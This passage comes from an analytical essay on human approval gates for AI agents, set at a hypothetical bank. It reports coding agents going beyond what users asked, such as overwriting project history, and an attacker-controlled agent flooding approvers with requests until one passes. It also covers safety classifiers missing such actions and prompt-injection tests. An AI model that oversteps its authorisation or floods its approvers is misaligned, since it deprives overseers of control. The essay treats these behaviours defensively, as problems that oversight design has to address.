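Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some probably brought the habit from their ordinary work. Others may not have cared what happened to a practice environment, or may not have understood the command. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar failure among 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects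 in some than in others. Giving a bank's analysts more rest may therefore not be enough to prevent such failures.

The study has other limits. Anthropic published it while making auto mode the default for most of its customers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't risking their own code or customers. The comparison covers only dangerous commands and doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that a classifier is better than constant prompts. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

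Approving a shell command is also very different from approving an account freeze. Reviewing freezes is part of a fraud analyst's main job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer doing something else. The analyst's catch rate is probably well above 13.6%, but a bank can't know that without measuring it.

### What people do in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use of Claude Code. This rate doesn't by itself prove inattention, because most of the requests are harmless. If 3% of them deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

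The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, so they can push back when a request is about the direction of the work. But they often reject a plan just to edit it, so the gap between 3% and 39% exaggerates how much more closely they review plans.

Users who remove the prompts are a stronger sign of fatigue. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how harmful the actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and may have done riskier work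 under manual approval, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Problems with user review were among the causes in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do; a few reports involved both. Because people chose what to publish, the reports can't show how often agents cause damage, but they do suggest that approval fatigue usually ends with somebody switching the gate off. Larkfield's analysts shouldn't be able to do that, but they can get much the same result by approving everything.

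Some evidence suggests that reviewers' habits also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise.

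Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, but they did not measure the code's quality and concede that the agents may have improved. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a reviewer who approves code has less to complain about. A fraud manager who sees approvals rising can tell whether reviewers have become habituated or the agent has improved only by checking whether the approved freezes were right.

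### What a tired approver is worth

The payroll example from earlier shows what a low catch rate does to the value of a gate. The agent had a 50% chance of being right that a thief had taken over a company's payroll account, and an approver who caught 80% of wrong freezes made the gate worth £7,515. With the testers' 13.6% and everything else unchanged, the comparison is:

- Automatic freeze: £2,500
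- Approval gate: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 20,000 − 0.5 × 0.864 × 15,000 − 10 = £2,535

The gate's advantage has shrunk from about £5,000 to £35. Below a catch rate of about 13%, the approver does more harm than good, and at the 5% seen late in the sessions the gate is worth only £1,890. Even with a temporary hold first, the value of review falls from £7,740 to £2,760 at a catch rate of 13.6%, because the approver doesn't use the extra time to think.

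These figures slightly understate the gate's value because they assume that a tired approver still refuses 5% of correct freezes. Someone who approves nearly everything changes very few of the decisions the bank pays her to review, and she rarely refuses a correct freeze. If she refuses none, the gate is worth £3,010 at a catch rate of 13.6% and £2,365 at 5%.

A bank can also create fatigue by employing too few reviewers. Suppose Larkfield's agent sends 400 requests a day and a proper review takes three minutes. The reviews would take 20 hours a day, but three reviewers with six productive hours each have only 18 hours between them.

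If reviewers keep to three minutes per request, 40 requests are left over every evening. After five days the backlog is 200, and a new request at the back of the queue waits more than three hours. To clear the queue each day, they have to cut the average review to 2.7 minutes, or to about 2.2 on a day with 500 requests. In the earlier cost formula, a backlog means the bank loses more money to delay, and shorter reviews mean a lower catch rate. The bank will probably end up with the lower catch rate, because managers are more likely to notice a backlog than a hurried approval.

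Each reviewer also decides about 133 requests a day and reaches the fiftieth after two and a half hours. A three-minute case review is less monotonous than a prompt that takes a few seconds, so the fall seen in the Anthropic study may not appear at the same point. Still, adding a fourth reviewer or cutting the load to 300 requests a day would leave some spare capacity for busy days.

### Fewer and larger decisions

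Larkfield can reduce the number of requests by combining those from the same case. If a typical case produces a hold, a freeze, a risk label and a letter, 400 requests become 100. At eight minutes per case, reviewers need a little over 13 hours instead of 20, and they see the full effect on a customer at once.

When four actions share one approval, a single careless click approves them all. That risk is acceptable if the actions concern the same customer and rest on the same evidence, since an analyst who is wrong to freeze the account is usually wrong to send the accompanying letter too. It is much less acceptable for 40 customers whom the agent has grouped as a suspected gang. Two of them may only have sold something to a money mule, so each account needs a separate review.

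Letting the agent work on a copy can also reduce the number of approval requests. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The system asks in advance only about actions it can't reverse, such as reading a password. An account freeze can't wait in a copy while money is moving, but many other actions can. The agent could draft changes to risk labels, case notes and blocking rules all day, and an analyst could review the combined result each afternoon.

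### Fixed rules for routine cases

Rules can decide whole categories of requests without human review. Suppose 200 of the 400 daily requests are routine and contain only two of the day's 20 errors. If a rule decides those, reviewers have more than five minutes for each of the remaining 200, and 9% of the requests they see are wrong instead of 5%. Both changes should help them stay alert. But the two errors among the routine requests now pass without review, so the rule should cover only actions that do little harm.

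Requiring approval for fewer actions can do little to reduce successful attacks. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, under their assumptions about fatigue, 35% of attacks succeeded when reviewers had to approve everything and 31% when they had to approve only amounts and new payees. Actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The ranking of the policies also changed with the assumed level of fatigue.

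People are not good at writing their own permission rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who decided every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, while those who first wrote standing rules blocked only about 40%, even though they saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which only postponed the decision. When asked, the rule-writers approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

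The session involved about two minutes of decisions, which is too short to test fatigue, and some of the excessive actions were as mild as phoning an airport. Yan also recruited part of the rule-writing group separately. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. Perhaps participants felt that their rules had already filtered the actions.

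Larkfield's rules should therefore settle cases by allowing, holding or refusing the agent's actions, and the fraud team, rather than each analyst, should write them. The team shouldn't base them on past approvals alone because, as Salerno and colleagues argue, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, not a preference. Before writing a rule that allows a kind of freeze analysts have approved 500 times, the bank should check how many of the affected customers turned out to be mules.

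### Limits on how often the agent may ask

An attacker who controls an agent can exploit approval fatigue by having the agent send requests until one is approved. To limit this, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built allows one waiting request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. In trials with a simulated approver who sometimes missed a changed detail, these limits reduced the success rate of request floods from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

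That roughly matches a simple calculation. In the earlier example of an agent that could ask three analysts, a bad freeze got through 49% of the time. At the same error rate, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed almost 99% of the time. The limits reduce the number of attempts but don't improve each decision. The exact range also depends on the simulated approver's assumed error rates.

If a lock stopped Larkfield's agent from making any more requests after three refusals, a gang could trigger it on purpose, just as it could use up a limit on freezes. The lock should instead apply only to the account or rule behind the refused requests, and it should alert a supervisor immediately.

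The bank also needs its own limit, based on how many requests the reviewers can handle. If they can handle 360 and 400 arrive, 40 will get poor attention or none. It is better to choose those 40 deliberately. Larkfield could let the least harmful actions run as short holds that expire, and have the analysts review the rest.

### Rotation and planted cases

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's work, and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. They haven't tested either idea. Rotation seems most likely to help if analysts switch to a different kind of work, such as an hour of investigation after an hour of approvals, because passing the same queue among three tired people would change little. Larkfield would also lose experience if it rotated people in from other teams, because an analyst who has seen hundreds of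 mule accounts knows what an ordinary motorbike sale looks like.

Planted cases are harmless fake requests that an approver should refuse, added to make bad requests less rare. If Larkfield added eight a day to the 400, they would take 24 minutes to review and raise the number of wrong requests from 20 to 28. An analyst who approves a planted case can find out within minutes, whereas a real wrongful freeze may not be discovered for weeks, if ever. This quick feedback is probably as valuable as the extra practice.

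Planting fake requests helps only if they resemble the agent's real mistakes. Otherwise, analysts just learn to spot the fakes. They may also start to assume that any strange request is a test and refuse a justified freeze. Larkfield would need only a few planted cases a month to learn whether its catch rate is closer to 80% or to 13.6%.

### An automated reviewer

The remaining option is to let a model do some or all of the reviewing. A model doesn't get tired and answers in seconds, and in the Anthropic study the model caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier in response.

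Another outside test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode against any of three Claude models, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, the classifier in an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A bank's reviewer could make the same mistake by treating approval of a hold as approval of an account freeze.

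The classifier's 17% miss rate is partly a choice. A fast first step leans towards blocking. Used alone, it missed 6.6% of the excessive actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second step reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic prefers this setting because users hate interruptions, but a bank might accept more false blocks in order to miss fewer excessive actions.

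The 89% and the 0.4% almost certainly don't apply to freezes. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's instructions and the agent's commands and judges whether the instructions authorised the commands. A model reviewing a freeze would, like the analyst, have no such instructions. It would have to judge whether the suspicion is true, and the records may not show that. If the two rates did apply, an automated reviewer that answered instantly would make the payroll gate worth about £9,100, more than a fresh human approver would. But if half of the wrong freezes look justified in the records, the model's catch rate falls to about 45% and the gate is worth about £5,800, less than with an alert analyst who can phone the employer.

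Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. This part of the design does apply to Larkfield, whose reviewing model should see the stored request and the bank's records but not the agent's argument for a freeze.

The reviewing model could screen proposals for the analyst instead of replacing her, but the effect depends on which proposals it passes on. Suppose it rejects 89% of the wrong proposals and sends her everything else. Errors in her queue fall from one in 20 to about one in 170, which makes her task duller and her approvals more automatic. Sending her only the proposals the model flags as doubtful makes the queue much shorter, but the other freezes then go ahead without human review.

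One compromise is to use the model to decide how much time reviewers spend on each request. Taking the error rates of Anthropic's fast first step as an illustration, the model would flag about 51 of the 400 daily requests, including 19 of the day's 20 errors. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on each flagged request and 90 seconds on each of the others, for a total of a little over 17 hours. A person would still decide every freeze, and more than a third of the flagged requests would deserve refusal. The one error among the other 349 would probably get through.

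Reviewers can approve excessive actions even when every one is correctly flagged. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the actions first and sent all seven excessive ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The flag should therefore include a reason that the analyst can check, such as a payroll run due in the morning.

A model can reasonably review actions alone when they do little harm and are easy to undo, such as short holds on disputed money, provided it hands over to a person when something looks wrong. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. Freezing payroll or isolating an order server is at least as serious. But this advice assumes that the reviewer reads each request, and Anthropic's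 own study suggests that many people won't after seeing 50 requests on the same screen that day.

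## Meeting the duties owed to the people affected

An analyst who approves freezes without reviewing them may also put her bank in breach of data-protection law. The EU and the UK have different rules for decisions made by a machine alone and decisions in which a person really took part, and a click on an approval screen isn't enough to show that a person really took part in a freeze. Customers also have rights to be notified, to complain and to obtain redress, though a ban on alerting suspects limits what a bank can tell them.

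### Automated decisions under EU and UK law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A freeze that blocks someone's wages almost certainly has such an effect. A two-hour hold on one disputed payment may not, although it could if the person's rent is due during the hold.

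The restriction is a ban with exceptions, and it applies even if nobody invokes it, as the EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. The GDPR's introductory text gives fraud prevention as an example of what a law may authorise, but a bank still has to point to a law that does so. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

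The case (C-634/21) is usually called SCHUFA, after a German company that scores people's ability to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that lenders made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because lenders relied on it heavily and almost always refused loans to people with low scores. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules by calling its score only preparation for someone else's decision.

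Larkfield's agent could be in a similar position if analysts freeze nearly every account it classifies as a probable mule. The comparison isn't exact, because the court was partly worried that OQ's lender couldn't explain a score another company had produced, whereas Larkfield runs both the agent and the review. The outcome also depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out. Because the ruling came after Brexit, UK courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

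The UK has since relaxed its version of the rule. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or union membership, which a customer's payments can easily reveal.

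The Act also forbids an organisation from automating a significant decision if it relies, even partly, on recognised legitimate interests, a new legal ground for using personal data. This ground covers preventing crime, so a fraud team might choose it without noticing the restriction. Larkfield lets its agent freeze an account without approval if someone has used the account from a known mule phone, so Larkfield would need a different legal ground for that rule.

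The UK safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. When a bank adds a real approver, the customer loses the right under these articles to have a person review the decision afterwards. That could leave him worse off if the approver had no way of learning about the motorbike. Larkfield should offer a review after every freeze, including those an analyst approved.

### What counts as real involvement

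The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* doesn't fully define "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling (the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour), and ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Any approval gate would pass that weaker test, even if the analyst approved everything without reading it, but a bank has to meet the stricter test of meaningful involvement.

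*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent. At Larkfield, the reviewing analyst should therefore have the authority to refuse, enough time to read the case, and some evidence besides the agent's own file.

Even a careful analyst approves nearly everything when the agent is usually right, which looks much like the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. So the bank should keep evidence of what its analysts did, such as the records they opened, the customers they phoned and the freezes they reduced to holds. If it had no such evidence for 10,000 approvals, the bank would have trouble arguing that people made the decisions.

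### How the EU AI Act treats fraud systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

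These duties probably wouldn't apply to Larkfield's agent even if the bank operated in the EU. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but the exception still applies if a lender later uses the output in a credit assessment. The exception doesn't cover systems that detect money laundering, but these fall outside the high-risk category anyway unless they are also meant to assess creditworthiness. An agent that looks for mule accounts therefore isn't classed as high-risk, whether a regulator regards its work as fraud detection or anti-money-laundering.

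A security agent could fall into the separate high-risk category for systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Disabling an employee's account for an hour to stop an intruder seems unlikely to count, since the draft excludes everyday operational decisions that don't materially change a worker's rights. But if the manufacturer also used the agent's findings to assess employees' behavior, the agent might well qualify.

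The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gave companies more time to comply by moving the start of the high-risk duties for both categories to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A private company's system already in use on the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so firms that install systems shortly before then may avoid the duties for years, though Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to them.

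### Michigan's false fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system also searched six years of old claims, some dating back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state added steep penalties to what it said people owed and took the money from their wages and tax refunds.

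By August 2015, the agency had made fraud findings in 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Many accounts give the number of people accused as about 40,000, which may come from the number of cases the computer decided alone.

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from Michigan's initial review and applies to findings that no human had checked, InsuranceNewsNet reports. The state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings survived appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure is less representative of all the findings, because innocent people were presumably more likely to appeal. A full review in 2017 reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades.

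Human involvement helped less than one might hope. Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and that 85% of those findings were wrong. People had some involvement in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. (On these figures, about 70% of all the findings were wrong, so the 85% can't also be right for the whole group.)

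The 44% error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the staff were careless. If 85% of the computer's flags in their cases were also wrong, and the staff never rejected a correct one, they would have had to catch about 86% of the errors to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and nobody knows how closely the staff looked. But the calculation shows that when most of an agent's proposals are wrong, a large share of the actions that even an attentive person approves can be wrong.

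In April 2016, the auditor found that the agency had failed in 2014 to properly notify many of the accused, which left them unable to appeal on time, according to Open Minds. Bridge Michigan describes a woman who declared bankruptcy and an electrician who the state said owed $13,000.

In 2017, Michigan settled one lawsuit by agreeing to give people notice of an accusation and time to respond, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). It also began refunding $20.8 million. A separate class action, filed in 2015, led to a $20 million settlement, which the state announced in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). More than 3,000 people were due to share it, with payments expected in early 2024, according to Bridge Michigan. They would receive less than $6,700 each on average,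 before any legal fees, almost nine years after the case began. The settlement covered only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, so many of the people accused received nothing from it.

### Notice, reasons and complaints

UK law gives customers more warning of a closure than of a freeze. For contracts with no fixed end date made on or after 28 April 2026, a bank must give 90 days' notice of closure instead of two months, and must give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The notice must also mention the right to complain to the bank and to the Financial Ombudsman Service, as the regulatory news service Vixio reports. Larkfield's motorbike seller opened his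 account six years ago, so he would still get only two months' notice.

These rules don't apply to a freeze, which only works if it takes effect at once. Regulation 71 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 covers blocks on cards and other means of payment. The bank must tell the customer and give reasons, beforehand if it can and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless that would compromise security or break another law. It must restore access as soon as practicable after the reasons for the block end.

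Larkfield's message should therefore go out when the freeze takes effect. It should tell the customer what he can't do, when the freeze is due to end, which number to call and how to complain. If the message is ready before the analyst approves the freeze, she can also check that it matches the action.

The ordinary complaints process is far too slow for a customer who needs Friday's wages. UK banks normally have 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment service, and only then can most customers take it to the ombudsman. Complaints about the use of personal data are no faster. National Law Review reports that a new duty under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 19 June 2026, gives organisations 30 days just to acknowledge a complaint. A customer who can't buy food needs to reach someone at the bank who can change the decision during the call.

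US customers have no general federal right to a human decision about a freeze, or to notice and reasons before a bank closes a deposit account. Narrower rules cover particular situations. If a customer reports an unauthorised electronic transfer, the bank must usually finish investigating within ten business days, or provisionally credit the disputed money if it needs longer. The bank must also notify a customer if it acted on a report from a consumer reporting agency, so that she can dispute mistakes in the report.

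US regulators can still punish freezes as unfair treatment, as they did with Bank of America. In December 2022, the CFPB penalised Wells Fargo for several practices, including freezing more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. These customers couldn't access any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The CFPB found that Wells Fargo could have taken steps that wouldn't have harmed them.

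### The ban on alerting suspects

A suspected mule is also a suspected money launderer, and the bank may have to report them to the authorities. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff can commit an offence by revealing that someone has made such a report or that an investigation is under way, if doing so is likely to harm an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. US law forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report.

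This conflicts with the duty to give reasons. For closures, the government allows banks limited flexibility to withhold the 90 days' notice, the specific reason or both where giving them would break other legal requirements, according to HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes*. The exception is reasonable, but a bank could overuse it because silence is safer for its staff. Larkfield should require a named person to record why it is withholding the reason in each case and set a date to review the decision.

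The ban applies only to revealing a report or an investigation. As part of the bank's ordinary checks, an analyst can normally still ask a suspected customer what three payments were for, or ask for the bill of sale, as long as she doesn't mention a report. The bank's lawyers should approve a short script for these calls, because a nervous analyst may otherwise say too much or avoid phoning.

Larkfield could use the same wording for every customer whose account it freezes, whether it suspects him of laundering money or thinks a thief has taken over his account. If only suspected launderers received a vague message, the message would reveal the suspicion. The agent shouldn't write these messages, and the bank's customer-service chatbot shouldn't have access to the case file, since a customer might get it to disclose a report just by asking why his card doesn't work.

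The customer can still get a proper review without seeing the evidence against him. He sends his explanation and any documents, and an analyst who had no part in the freeze compares them with the full file. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a similar rule for bodies that process data for law enforcement. They may withhold the usual safeguards to protect an investigation, but only if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. That exception doesn't cover a bank's ordinary processing, but Larkfield could voluntarily commit to reconsidering its freezes on the same terms.

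Such a review is less fair than an open one. The motorbike seller may send proof of his salary because he doesn't know that the problem is the three transfers. The reviewer can solve this by asking him about them. In other cases, the question would reveal what investigators know, so the reviewer has to look for innocent explanations on the customer's behalf.

### Lifting the freeze and repairing the damage

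If the customer phones at five o'clock on Thursday and emails the bill of sale, any fraud analyst on duty should be able to lift the freeze, including the one who approved it. The analyst first checks that the caller is the customer by calling a phone number the bank held before that morning's login from a new phone, because a thief who had taken over the account would also ask the bank to lift the freeze.

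The analyst also has to check whether the bank has reported the money as suspicious. If it has, and the suspicion remains, paying the money out could be an offence unless the authorities consent. They have seven working days to refuse. If they do, the bank normally has to wait another 31 days, which a court can extend. A freeze meant to last 24 hours can therefore last weeks, and the analyst needs a decision from the employee responsible for these reports before she lifts it.

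The delay needn't cover the whole account. Since January 2024, UK law has let a bank release money from an account if it keeps back at least the amount it suspects. Larkfield could keep the £4,800 and let the customer use his wages. An analyst should be able to make this partial release within minutes, while the full review continues.

For the full review, Larkfield might set a deadline of one hour when the freeze blocks wages, rent or medicine, and four hours otherwise. After the complaints of 2025, Thai banks promised turnaround times of four hours to one working day, so these deadlines aren't unrealistic for a bank with staff on call. If nobody decides by the deadline, the request should go to a manager.

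Lifting the freeze restores access but leaves the other damage in place:

| Damage | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|
| A failed rent payment of £650 | Offers to resend it the same day, refunds any late fee and, if he wants, writes to his landlord to accept the blame |
| Bounced bills | Tells him which ones failed, and pays the charges |
| A fraud marker shared with other firms | Withdraws it, informs the firms that received it, and checks a few days later that it has gone |
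| Risk labels and case notes | Corrects them, so that the agent doesn't treat the mistaken freeze as evidence next time |
| Other losses, such as a missed hotel booking | Asks him about them and compensates him |

The fraud marker can do the most lasting harm. UK banks share markers through databases such as the one run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. A marker for a suspected money mule can stay there for six years and lead other banks to refuse him an account. Data-protection law generally requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it passed the data to. Larkfield can avoid much of this work by waiting until the review is over before filing a marker. The marker can usually wait because the freeze already stops money from leaving the account.

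### Should lifting need as much approval as freezing?

There is a good case for strict rules on lifting freezes and reconnecting contained systems. Reversibility decides which actions wait for a person, and releasing suspect money is often less reversible than freezing it. Someone can lift a mistaken freeze, but the bank may never recover money that has left. Gangs also have a reason to bribe or deceive whoever can release an account. If a security team reconnects an infected computer too early, the intruder may reach the rest of the network.

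One argument against requiring approval to lift a freeze is that freezing needed approval because it harms the customer, and lifting the freeze ends that harm. Each extra approval leaves an innocent person without their money for longer and makes keeping a freeze easier than admitting a mistake.

The value of a second approver depends on how often the first one is wrong and how much harm the delay does. Suppose 95% of the people whose accounts an analyst wants to release are innocent, and waiting for a second approver does each of them £100 of harm. The delay then costs an average of £95 per release. If the second approver stops half of the mistaken releases, each of which would lose £4,800, she saves an average of £120 per release, so requiring her approval is slightly better than releasing on one person's word. If the analyst is right 99% of the time, she saves only £24, while the delay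 costs £99. If the analyst is right 95% of the time but wages are due and the delay does each innocent person £400 of harm, the delay costs £380 and she still saves only £120.

One analyst should be enough to unfreeze an ordinary personal account, with a colleague checking a sample of releases the next day for signs of bribery. Two approvers make more sense for an account that a thief may have taken over, such as the company's payroll account, because the person asking for the release could be the thief. Even then, one analyst could release wages to employees the company has paid before, in their usual amounts and to their usual accounts, and leave everything else frozen until a second person agrees.

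The analyst who approved a freeze may lift it alone, but if she wants to keep it after the customer has sent evidence, someone else should decide. She has already judged him from the same file and may dismiss his evidence, such as a bill of sale, as something a money mule would fake.

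## Testing whether the gate works

A risk manager who takes over Larkfield's gate a year after it went live will find rules, limits, an approval screen and a log of about 100,000 decisions. She still has to find out whether the agent can act without approval, whether the action that runs is the one somebody approved, and whether approvers refuse bad requests. Engineers can answer the first two questions by testing a copy of the system, and the gate fails if any one of those tests fails. She can only estimate how often approvers refuse bad requests, and she needs many cases to do it.

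### What auditors can borrow

No audit standard seems to have been written for approval gates on AI agents. The closest thing is *Human review*, a checklist from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. The ICO expects organisations to have a written test plan with a sampling method, a sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances. It also expects manageable caseloads and a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason. It leaves organisations to set all the numbers.

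Financial auditors have the same problem when a manager signs off a set of accounts. The US audit regulator's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (PCAOB, 2013) warns that a signature is little or no evidence that the review works. An auditor also may not infer that a control works because she found no errors in the accounts. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, adds that she should look at how the reviewer investigated discrepancies and what he concluded, and that asking management isn't enough. By this standard, Larkfield's 100,000 logged decisions show that people clicked but are little or no evidence that the gate works.

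Published evaluations of human review in banks and security teams are scarce too. Bono's trial with reported emails is the most useful one for security. In fraud work, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) had analysts accept or decline an online retailer's payments when a deployed model was unsure. A later experiment, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), reproduced the analysts' working conditions more closely. Both tested whether explanations of the model's score help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment on loans in which structured disagreement between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. In *Credit where credit is due*, the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, tested whether consumers, rather than bank staff,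 can spot errors in automated credit decisions.

None of these studies measured how often bank staff refuse a wrongful freeze proposed by an AI agent, so Larkfield can't look up a typical rate and has to measure its own.

### Tests on a copy of the system

The copy should run the same software versions as the live system, with the same permissions and limits but invented customers.

| Test | What the tester does | The gate passes if |
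|---|---|---|
| Unapproved call | Calls the account system with the agent's own credentials, then tries other routes to the same effect, such as a high-risk label | The account stays open and the log shows each attempt |
| Changed parameters | Approves a 24-hour freeze, then changes the account or duration in the agent's next message, in the command that resumes the run, and in the stored request | The changed freeze never runs |
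| Reused approval | Sends one approval twice, sends it to two copies of the executing service at once, and restores a saved run from before the freeze | The account system receives one freeze in total |
| Expired approval | Approves a request and delays execution until after the expiry time | Nothing runs |
| Limit reached | Requests 25 automatic freezes in an hour when the limit is 20, some at the same moment and some through sub-agents | Exactly 20 run and a manager gets an alert |
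| Approver unavailable | Ignores a request and every escalation | The refusal or temporary hold chosen for that action applies, and any hold ends on time |
| Lost record | Disconnects the log before an approval, then separately deletes an old entry | No freeze runs without a record, and the deletion is detectable |

The tester also needs to check that a valid approval freezes the right account, because a gate that rejects every request would pass most of these tests. She should repeat the simultaneous requests many times, since two copies of a program may collide only occasionally.

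The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built uses a chained log to make deletions detectable. Each entry includes a digest of the one before, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Removing the most recent entries doesn't, so the bank should regularly store the latest digest somewhere else. The bank should also rerun the whole list after every software update, since the same researchers' runtime audit showed that an update can leave a known fault in place.

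The live system's settings may differ from the copy's, so Larkfield should compare the two even after the gate passes its tests on the copy. Then, each month, someone outside the fraud team should take the account system's own list of freezes and match every freeze by the agent to one approval or one standing permission. An unmatched freeze means there is a way around the gate. An approval without a freeze may mean that a mule kept his account because of a software error. This check is easy to automate and covers every real freeze, so I expect it to find problems that the tester never thought of.

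### Planting bad requests

The bank has to send approvers some bad requests to find out whether they refuse them. The Anthropic study did this once, by swapping a dangerous command into each tester's session. A bank needs to do it continuously and without announcing the tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a US government study of clinical laboratories, most of which got perfect scores on tests they knew about. The same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the samples were disguised as ordinary work. They had been giving the announced tests to their most experienced staff or repeating the analysis.

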